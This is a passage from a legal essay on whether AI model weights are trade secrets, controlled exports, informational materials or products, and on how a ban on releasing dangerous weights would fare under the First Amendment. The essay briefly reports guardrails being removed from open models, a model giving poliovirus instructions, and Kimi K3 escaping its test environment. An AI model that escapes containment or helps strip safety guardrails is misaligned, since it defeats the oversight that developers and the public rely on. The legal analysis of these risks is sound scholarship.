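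Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Treating all distillation as trade secret theft would therefore be far too broad. The legal claim has to rest on how the distiller got the outputs and what was secret about them.

### Contract and computer-access law

Contract law covers some of this gap. Anthropic said the campaigns violated its terms of service, and a claim for breach of contract does not require a secret. But if a reseller opened the accounts, Anthropic would have to show that the reseller was acting for the developer, or sue only the reseller. It would also have to enforce any judgment against a company in China. Someone who later downloads a distilled model has no contract with Anthropic.

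The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. Someone who uses a valid account to distil a model could make the same argument.

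A distiller whom the company has already blocked is in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act. But it found Power Ventures liable because Power Ventures had kept accessing Facebook after being told to stop, and had evaded Facebook's blocks. According to Anthropic, the resellers replaced each banned account with a new one, which looks quite similar. However, a claim under the Act would penalise the access, and would not necessarily stop anyone from using a model trained on the results.

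Anthropic described a mostly technical response: better detection, stricter account checks, sharing information with other companies, and changes that would make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation.

### Whether copying weights is theft

A developer still has its model after a hacker "steals" it. The case of Sergey Aleynikov shows how much this can matter. On his last day at Goldman Sachs in June 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of source code to a server in Germany. He was leaving for a start-up that would pay him over $1 million a year to build a competing system. A jury convicted him of two federal crimes, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

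In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit reversed both of Aleynikov's convictions. One was under the National Stolen Property Act, which forbids moving stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" across state lines. The court held that stolen goods must be physical when the thief takes them, and Aleynikov had taken only intangible code. Carrying it to Chicago later on a laptop did not turn it into stolen goods. The court cited an earlier decision about codes that truckers used to get money at truck stops. In that case, another court had refused to treat "simply sequences of digits" as goods, a description that also fits weights.

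This rule makes the method of theft important. Orrick's *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013), a law firm article, explains that the same court upheld Samarth Agrawal's conviction 15 months later. The facts were very similar, but Agrawal had printed his employer's code on paper. Nobody would print the weights of a large model, but an employee might take a company drive that contained them. In *Aleynikov* the Second Circuit left open whether taking a disc or thumb drive would be enough, though uploading the same file would not be.

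Aleynikov's other conviction was under the Economic Espionage Act, which then required the secret to relate to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. Goldman kept its trading system secret to preserve its value and never meant to sell or license it, so the court held that the Act did not apply. Judge Guido Calabresi agreed reluctantly and urged Congress to reconsider.

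Congress did so within months. The U.S. Congress' *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012* (2012) extended the crime to secrets about any product or service that a company uses, or intends to use, in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill's sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, said this would cover internal code like Goldman's, according to Orrick's *President Obama Signs into Law the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act* (2013). The new wording clearly covers the weights behind a paid chatbot. It probably also covers a model that a company uses only internally, if that model helps run or develop a commercial service.

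The amendment came too late to apply to Aleynikov, but New York prosecutors charged him under a 1967 state law that forbids making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material with intent to appropriate its use. A jury convicted him on one count and the trial judge set the verdict aside, but the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld its reinstatement in 2018. The court accepted that code itself might be intangible, but held that his copy was physical because it took up space on the server's hard drive. It also held that he could appropriate the code's use without depriving Goldman of it.

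The two rulings are compatible because federal law required the stolen thing to be tangible, while New York law required only a tangible copy. Secret weights copied to a server would meet that requirement under the New York court's reading of "tangible". Prosecutors would still have to prove that the file was secret scientific material, which Aleynikov had not disputed about the trading code.

So copying weights can be a serious crime without being theft of goods. The law can treat a trade secret as property for other purposes, such as when a company claims compensation because the government forced it to disclose one.

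### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The most prominent criminal case about AI secrets involved confidential documents rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of them to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

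The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes documents about Google's specialised AI chips, its network cards, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. A competitor could learn from them how to build the machines for training a model, but would not have a trained model.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Espionage is the more serious crime, and it requires knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body connected with it. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August but kept those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage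 by US judge* (2026) reports that he found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

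If an employee took weights to a private Chinese company, prosecutors could charge theft of trade secrets without showing any link to the Chinese government. Under the espionage ruling, they would need evidence of such a link to charge economic espionage, and the company's nationality would not be enough.

No American court seems to have decided a case yet in which the claimed secret was the weights themselves. Proving that weights are a trade secret might be simpler than it was for the Google documents in Ding's trial. Ding's lawyer argued that the documents did not meet the definition of a trade secret, and jurors had to mark which ones did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. If someone stole the complete weights of a closed model, the court would have one file to consider, and the owner could easily explain why a competitor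 would want it.

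## Weights as controlled technology and as products

A company that holds model weights as a trade secret can normally sell them to anyone, but export controls can stop it from sending them abroad or sharing them with a foreign national at home. Officials decide what to control mainly by what an item can do, so they can add weights to a control list without deciding whether anyone owns them.

### Entry 4E091

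The United States first added model weights to its list of items that may need an export licence in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, and took effect a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created an entry for weights, numbered 4E091.

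In that numbering, 4 stands for computers, D for software and E for technology, which the export regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use something. By choosing E, the bureau put weights in the same class as blueprints and know-how, although the rule describes AI models as software programs. A developer who argues that weights are information could cite the entry, but the letter mainly determines which licensing rules apply and would matter little in a First Amendment case.

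The entry covered a model's weights only if all of these were true:

1. Training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds such as fine-tuning.
2. Nobody had published the weights.
3. The model was more than a lightly retrained version of a published one. A developer could add at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations to published weights and keep the result private without a licence.
4. The model had used at least as many operations as a developer would need to match the most capable published model.

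Engineers usually estimate training operations by multiplying the number of parameters used per token by the number of training tokens, then by six. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold. A model that uses 104 billion parameters per token, like Kimi K3, would reach the threshold after training on about 160 trillion tokens.

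The bureau used computation as a proxy for ability because the two generally rise together, and because developers fix a computing budget before training starts. It accepted that better measures might appear. Computation is a poor measure for distilled models, which can reach similar abilities with much less of it.

Under the fourth condition, the threshold would have risen whenever someone published a stronger model. If a Chinese company had done so, American companies could have exported weaker closed models freely. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one.

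Exporters needed a licence to send weights that met the conditions to any destination. Officials would presume against granting one, except for 18 partners such as Japan, Germany and Britain. Companies based in those places could also use an exception to the licence requirement, with security conditions for some storage sites. The bureau justified this strictness on the grounds that a single theft is permanent, because a thief can copy the file indefinitely. The rule also reached some foreign companies, because its text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applies to weights trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. Fine-tuning the weights elsewhere would not remove the control.

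The entry controlled who could hold the file but placed no new restriction on using a model through a website or a programming interface.

### Why published information is exempt

American export regulations generally do not apply to technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. A developer that might have needed a licence under 4E091 to email its weights to one company in Brazil therefore did not need one to post them publicly.

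The usual practical reason for the exemption is that a licence cannot restrict who gets a file once anyone can download it. An article in Just Security similarly argues that controls on open models would be porous and ineffective. It proposes that governments assess the risk of each model and choose a suitable form of release.

The other reason for the exemption is that the constitutional objection to prior restraints also applies here. The Justice Department warned as early as 1978 that licensing the publication of private cryptography research would be unconstitutional. The exemption lets the government control exports without a judge having to decide whether such licensing is constitutional each time somebody publishes a paper.

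The bureau also had policy reasons for exempting open weights in 2025. It wrote that small research groups used them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and that small companies had built many of the best translation tools on them. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". It also knew of no open model above the threshold.

The practical reason is convincing for weights that are already public. It does not justify exempting their first publication, because the weights can still be kept from other people until a developer posts the file. The hypothetical ban on publishing dangerous weights would apply to that first publication.

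Commerce has already made exceptions to the exemption. Some encryption software stays under control after publication unless the publisher meets certain conditions. Since 2020, files ready for 3D printing a gun have also stayed under control, even if they are on the internet. The department could write a similar exception for weights, but that would invite a First Amendment challenge. Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include speech safeguards whether or not weights are speech.

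Some releases described as open may not qualify as published. The first LLaMA model would not have met the definition when Meta offered it only to approved researchers under a restrictive licence. Muse Glimmer, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, would meet it. A licence that lets people share the weights but forbids some uses is harder to classify, because it restricts use more than redistribution.

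### From a listed file to a letter and a rule about chips

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule that created entry 4E091, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The announcement did not repeal the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded on 12 May 2026 that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury therefore advised exporters that 4E091 was still legally in effect.

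A month later Commerce restricted two models without using the entry. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Lawfare reports that officials were worried about a possible way around the models' cybersecurity guardrails. It calls this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

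The letter stretched the law much further than 4E091 did. Sending a file of weights abroad is an export in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic's customers received only answers. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau had long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American server, provided they cannot download the software or obtain controlled technology. On 18 June, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked Commerce for its legal basis and whether it would go through public rulemaking if it meant to apply such a control generally.

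Commerce lifted the requirement in stages. On 26 June it exempted a list of named recipients of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The withdrawal did not settle the legal question. The day after the first letter, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download under a permissive licence.

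The bureau finally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The replacement has no entry for weights. Instead, it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as a way to stop companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy.

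Khawam recommended a similar approach in September, arguing that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. A Chinese developer needs many chips to train a large model, even though copying the model's weights takes only a disk.

An American developer can now send closed weights to most countries without a licence. An unlisted item normally needs one only for embargoed destinations, certain users such as sanctioned companies, and certain uses such as weapons, though Commerce can also require one by sending the exporter a letter. Developers are therefore less regulated than in January 2025 but have less warning, because they could read the conditions of 4E091 before training a model, whereas they cannot predict when a letter will come.

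### Are weights "informational materials"?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the President restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency, and the Treasury uses it for most sanctions. But Congress has barred him from using the Act to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". This exemption applies regardless of format, and the Act's examples include publications, films, phonograph records, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

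The 2018 law behind today's export regulations incorporates this limit, so its wording matters for export controls as well as sanctions. The limit has an exception for some items that officials controlled for security reasons under an older export act. Congress has since repealed most of that act, so the exception's current scope is unclear.

A developer has a reasonable textual argument that weights qualify as informational materials. The list includes CD-ROMs and records, which also require a machine to read, and the bureau itself classified weights as a kind of information. In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, partly because the restrictions would have regulated informational materials such as the videos users exchanged.

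The government would answer that people want to see, hear or read what each of those examples contains, whereas most people want weights to run a model. Its stronger argument would be that exempting all useful information would also exempt the design of a missile guidance system, which Congress plainly did not intend. A court would therefore have to read the exemption more narrowly, most likely as covering material that people use for its ideas or expression. Weights that a university publishes with a paper might qualify, but those of a general-purpose commercial model probably would not.

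Under Treasury rules, the exemption also does not cover material that is not yet fully created when the parties make their deal. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit accepted this limit and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had dealt with Iranian companies over a program and database about chemical manufacturing. The exemption would therefore protect a published file of weights more readily than hosted access to the same model, because the file is already complete, while a chatbot's answers do not exist until users ask their questions. The First Amendment would protect hosted access more readily, because answers are easier to call speech than weights are.

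None of this would affect the hypothetical ban, because the exemption limits only the President and his officials. Congress can still restrict informational materials with a new statute, subject to the Constitution.

### Software that nobody can control

The emergency-powers act lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest, so its reach also depends on what counts as property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that some software cannot be property.

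The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mix people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. By then the developers had given up the ability to change or remove its central programs, so they could not have stopped the hackers from using it. Six other users sued the Treasury.

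The Fifth Circuit ruled for them because nobody could own the programs or exclude anyone from them. The Treasury argued that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. The court disagreed, reasoning that the programs were not contracts because they involved no second party, and were tools for providing a service rather than services themselves. It accepted that this left a gap in the law but said only Congress could fill it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

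Weights that a developer has permanently released look similar to the immutable smart contracts in *Van Loon*. Suppose the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese developer and an American later downloaded its model from an unrelated website. The developer could not alter that copy, withdraw it or keep anyone from using it, so under *Van Loon* it seems to have no remaining interest in the copy.

The comparison is limited, though, because everyone who used Tornado Cash used the same programs on a shared network, whereas each copy of a model sits on a disk whose owner can delete it. The Treasury can still block the disk if its owner is a sanctioned person. Treasury regulations also count copyrights as property, so a foreign developer that owned copyright in its weights might keep an interest in every copy. The developer probably does not own that copyright under American law, which makes the model harder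 to sanction.

The Treasury could still sanction the developer itself. Americans could then not pay for its hosted service or hire it to customise a model, even if they kept using files they already had. *Van Loon* binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it does not limit export controls, which apply to commodities, software and technology whether or not they are anyone's property.

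### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The draft resembles 4E091 except in its treatment of a new open release:

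| | US entry 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | A licence above the threshold | A licence for listed technologies |
| Publishing weights for the first time | No licence | Apparently a licence, with a simpler procedure |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| Use through a website or programming interface | No new restriction | Not covered |

The American exemption lets a developer remove its own weights from export control by publishing them. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, but it also provides simplified licensing for open-source exports, which would be unnecessary if publication alone exempted them. If the final rules require a license for open-source releases, officials could refuse or delay the release of a successor to Kimi K3. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and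 the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

Requiring a licence before open release would restrict publication much as the hypothetical ban would. A Chinese developer could not use the First Amendment to challenge its own government's refusal to grant a licence.

### Mushrooms and aeronautical charts

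Product liability law, unlike export controls, applies after someone is hurt. In the United States, a company that sells a defective product can be strictly liable for the resulting injuries, meaning that the victim does not have to prove carelessness. This rule applies only to products, so developers have good reason to argue that weights are not products.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* is the main American case on whether information counts as a product, and Krause used it when she compared printable-gun files to aeronautical charts. Two mushroom hunters became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, because fear of lawsuits might otherwise keep authors and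 publishers from sharing ideas. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

The judges had to distinguish earlier cases in which courts held makers of aeronautical charts liable after plane crashes. They described charts as technical tools and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product.

Weights resemble the chart more than the book, but a language model often causes harm through words, and people can use the same weights as either. Suppose a phone app identifies mushrooms from photographs and labels a death cap as edible. The user relies on the app as a pilot relies on a chart. If she instead asks a chatbot built on the same weights for an essay on edible fungi, and it makes the same error, the case looks much more like *Winter*. The distinction between chart and book therefore works better for particular uses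 of a model than for the weights file.

American courts have mostly decided whether product law applies to software by looking at the specific part a claim concerns. In the social media addiction litigation, a federal judge in California considered the platforms' features one at a time in 2023, comparing parental controls to physical safety devices, and declined to decide whether whole platforms were products. The judge in *Garcia* likewise allowed product claims about a chatbot app's design but not about the ideas in its conversations.

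In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit considered whether a small model was a product under New Jersey law. The model was a risk score that New Jersey used to help judges decide whom to release before trial. It combined nine facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier convictions, much as a regression combines its inputs. Days after one defendant was released, he killed June Rodgers' son, and she sued the foundation that had developed the score. The court held that the score was not a product because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and because it was information and guidance rather than a tangible thing.

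*Rodgers* would help a developer that gives its weights away, though the decision is not binding precedent. It would help less if the model's output takes effect without a person reviewing it. A judge could read the risk score in *Rodgers* and disregard it, but a passenger in a car steered by a model cannot review the model's output before the car acts on it.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove most of this uncertainty by classifying AI systems as products and letting injured people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Because the bill refers to systems, a developer that published only weights could still argue that it had supplied a component.

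### The European directive

European Union legislation has already settled part of the question. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or through the cloud. A manufacturer is liable without fault for death, injury, damage to a consumer's property, and the loss of data the victim did not use professionally.

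The directive's introductory text excludes information, giving the contents of e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. It treats printer-ready manufacturing files as products, because they control machinery. That gives a fairly clear answer for most items near the line:

| Item | Is it a product? |
|---|---|
| An e-book about mushrooms | No, because its contents are information |
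| A program's source code, printed for study | No |
| A file that makes a 3D printer produce a part | Yes |
| A chatbot on a company's server | Yes |
| Weights inside a car's driving software | Yes, as a component |
| A file of weights on a public website | Probably, if the release is commercial |

The last row is the difficult one. A developer could argue that a bare file of weights is information, since it does nothing without other software. The EU's AI Act partly supports this by treating a model as only one component of an AI system. But source code is outside the directive because people can read it as well as turn it into a working program. Weights are already in the form a machine uses, like a manufacturing file, so they are closer to software. The argument also stops mattering once someone builds the weights into a product, because a component can be intangible and its manufacturer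 can be liable for its defects.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a model as a hobby is not liable under it, even if a company later builds that model into a product it sells, though the company can be. A release is commercial if the developer charges for it, and generally also if the developer takes personal data in return. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that publishes weights for free and earns money from hosting the same model. The exemption is also limited to software that people may freely use, modify and redistribute, and many open-weight licences restrict use.

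Victims may also benefit from the fact that weights are hard to understand. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its connection with the injury, a court must presume the missing element once the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant can then try to disprove it, which would be hard for a developer that cannot explain why its model gave a dangerous answer.

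Kimi K3 reached the market in July 2026, so the older European rules apply to it. The new rules will apply to a company that substantially modifies it and sells the result next year.

### When a stranger has changed the weights

A small change to the toy unit can make a machine dangerous. Suppose a manufacturer uses the unit to control an industrial press. The first input is 1 when the safety guard is closed, and the second is 1 when the worker pushes the start button. With a bias of −1.5, the press runs only if both inputs are 1. If a stranger changes the bias to −0.5, the press also starts when the worker pushes the button with the guard open.

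Under the European directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it to use counts as its manufacturer. The change to the press would qualify because it creates a danger the original maker had not planned for. The stranger would be liable for a crushed hand, but would have a defence if the injury came from a part the change did not affect, such as a cracked hydraulic line.

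The original manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Whether an open-weight developer can use this defence depends heavily on the words "outside the manufacturer's control". Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control over a modification that it authorises or consents to. The Apache 2.0 licence expressly permits modification, so an injured person could argue that the developer consented to every fine-tuned version. The developer would reply that general permission to alter a file is not approval of a particular alteration it has never seen. The directive's introductory text slightly supports the developer, because it says that merely making it technically possible to connect other components to a product is not consent. The developer seems to have the better argument, but a court could read the wording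 differently.

New York courts have considered the same problem with physical machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the manufacturer of a plastic-moulding machine was not liable for its design after an employer cut a hole in the safety gate, even though the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court let a claim proceed because there was evidence that a forklift's maker had deliberately built it to work without its guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard, the court held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about removing a safety device even when it is not liable for the design.

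An open-weight developer would rather rely on *Robinson*, but its situation is closer to *Lopez*. It distributes the model in a form that people can retrain, often advertises this as an advantage, and knows that some of them will train away the guardrails. It could answer that the product is meant to be modified, like steel or lumber, and that whoever removed the guardrails made the dangerous choice. That answer is persuasive if the person who removed them meant to cause harm. But if a small company accidentally weakened a guardrail while training the model on its customer records, and the developer knew that this often happened, an injured customer would have a plausible claim under *Liriano* that the developer should have warned the company.

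## Which limits on releasing weights each classification allows

Product liability makes a developer pay after its model has hurt someone. A government that wants to prevent the harm may try to ban developers from publishing the most dangerous weights. The hypothetical ban would cover any model that poses an imminent threat to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. The Anthropic draft behind that threshold also requires the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

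Suppose government testers place a new model above the threshold, and the developer goes to court because it wants to release the weights. The judge's classification of the weights would largely determine who has to prove what:

| If weights are | The test is | To win |
|---|---|---|
| Pure speech | Strict scrutiny | The government must show a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would serve it as well |
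| A mixture of speech and function | Intermediate scrutiny, if the ban is content-neutral | The government must show an important interest, substantial evidence, and no much greater burden on speech than it needs |
| Only a device | Rational-basis review | The developer must show that no rational legislator could have supported the ban |

### If weights are pure speech

Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so the parties would argue mostly about whether the government had a less restrictive option. The developer might offer to filter dangerous material out of the training data or share the weights only with vetted laboratories. It might also argue that the government should screen orders for synthetic DNA instead. The government would need evidence that each alternative would leave people in considerably more danger.

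The most useful evidence would come from testing the weights after someone had tried to remove the guardrails, since anyone with the file can try that. It would also help to run a controlled trial in which some people attempt a relevant laboratory task with the model and others with only a search engine and existing open models, because a ban achieves little if people can already download something equally capable. *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, which had collected CDT's comment, warned that the risks would persist if other countries did not restrict similar models.

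*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a researcher who told an open Chinese model without guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. The exchange is alarming and shows that the guardrails were gone, but it would be weaker in court because a judge would also want to know whether the answer was correct and whether it went beyond a textbook.

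The government can sometimes pass strict scrutiny. The D.C. Circuit (2024) assumed that this test applied to the law forcing the sale of TikTok and upheld the law on national security grounds. In *Governing AI R&D*, an earlier version of their paper on constitutional law, Mark and Scher (2025) also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack anyone.

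*Holder* helps the government less than Mark and Scher suggest. The Court stressed that the law covered only help coordinated with the groups, and that the plaintiffs could still say what they liked about those groups independently. A developer that posts weights offers them to everyone, and nearly all the people who would lose access under the ban have nothing to do with terrorism.

### If weights mix speech and function

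The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the best recent guide to how judges apply intermediate scrutiny when the government relies on national security. Congress had made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The government said it wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users.

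TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting such information. The Court held that Congress may act on a prediction if it draws a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. The record showed that China had spent years gathering data on Americans and that Chinese law could make companies hand data over. The government did not have to show that China had ever used TikTok in this way. It also did not have to choose TikTok's alternatives, such as disclosure rules or limits on data sharing, because intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option.

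The government could therefore defend the hypothetical ban before anyone had used open weights in an attack, but it would still need a record specific to the danger. For the risk of a model evading control, it might cite MacCarthy's account of Kimi K3 escaping from its test environment without breaking into anyone else's systems. One escape during a test is some evidence that such models can get around restrictions, but by itself it is little evidence that they could cause a billion dollars in damage.

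The government could also have trouble defending a limit on release if its evidence must stay secret. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case on the public record and did not consider the classified evidence. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that the Court had "no business" using evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The best proof that a model can design a pathogen may be the design itself, which is too dangerous to put in a public court file.

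TikTok's case also differs from a developer's in ways that might matter. The Court stressed that its holding was narrow, and a sale would have ended the ban. Officials had negotiated with ByteDance for years before Congress acted. The Court contrasted this with *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), in which Massachusetts lost because it had not considered milder measures that worked elsewhere. According to MacCarthy, the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. If the government banned an open release without first trying to review one, the developer would have a good argument under *McCullen*.

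### If weights are only a device

The hypothetical ban would easily survive rational-basis review. Congress would not need tests, trials or even a hearing to justify it, because the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that a legislature may act on "rational speculation" without evidence.

Limits that an agency imposed without a new statute would be harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has general power to restrict the release of open weights. They rely on *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could settle a question of major economic or political importance. They also consider the Defense Production Act too risky a basis for such rules, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict access to products.

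Even if weights are classified as a device, the First Amendment might still apply to limits on releasing them. In the TikTok case, the Court assumed without deciding that heightened scrutiny applied to a law regulating a company's ownership, which is not speech, because losing the app would burden its users' speech. Justice Sotomayor thought this was clear enough to decide, but the majority said the Court had never set out a clear framework for laws that burden speakers by regulating something non-expressive. People who want to fine-tune a model to express their own views could similarly claim that limits on releasing weights burden their speech.

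### Does a danger threshold regulate content or function?

If weights have some speech protection, the case could depend on whether the ban is content-based, because a content-based ban would face strict scrutiny. Writing in Lawfare about California's Senate Bill 1047, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued that this kind of safety law restricts weights because of what they do. *Corley* supports their argument, since the court allowed a law to restrict a program because of its capacity to make a computer decrypt DVDs. The hypothetical ban likewise names no topic or opinion, so a model below the threshold could still criticise the government's pandemic policy.

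The ban is arguably content-based because a tester finds out whether a model is dangerous by asking it for instructions to make a pathogen and reading the answer. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, but they accept that such instructions would be speech and that a court might well treat text-based safety tests as content-based. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, sees only narrow room for states to regulate what AI systems produce.

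Two passages in the TikTok opinion help the developer. The Supreme Court noted that a law can be content-based if it defines speech by its function or purpose, and cited the ban in *Holder* as an example. So the government cannot win just by saying that its ban targets function. The Court also treated it as a sign of neutrality that TikTok could not escape the law by changing what it said. The developer, however, might escape the hypothetical ban by removing virology papers from the training data and retraining the model. If Paradis is right that choosing training data is like editing a compilation, the ban would press the developer to change its speech.

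But Corley could also have avoided liability by posting only a version of the program that no longer decrypted anything, and the law he broke was still content-neutral. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a rule about signs is not content-based merely because an official has to read the sign to apply it. The same may be true of a limit on releasing weights that requires a tester to read the model's answers.

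Whether a capability threshold is content-neutral probably depends on which danger the government has in mind. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers or evades its developer's controls does damage without informing or persuading anyone, so a threshold based on these abilities regulates function in the sense used in *Corley*. But when a model coaches a novice through making a virus, the harm depends on what the novice learns from its words. The government could reply that it is banning the model, not the instructions, since the ban would not apply to a person who published the same instructions. That reply supports neutrality, but it also raises the question of why the government did not restrict the instructions themselves.

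Congress would therefore be wise to write the threshold in separate parts, so that a court could uphold the part on cyberattacks even if it struck down the part on biological weapons. Congress should also collect enough evidence on biological weapons to satisfy strict scrutiny.

A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by using computing power as the trigger. A limit of 10²⁶ training operations does not depend on what a model might say, though Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to limits on size as well. But size is a poor guide to danger, so a size threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. NTIA observed that people make sexual abuse images of children using models with far fewer than the 10 billion parameters the government then used to identify powerful models. A capability threshold follows the danger more closely but looks more like regulation of content.

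### A licence before release

Most current proposals would let officials decide case by case about each model, rather than rely on a threshold that applies automatically. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to give officials this power, and that their draft would also override state AI laws.

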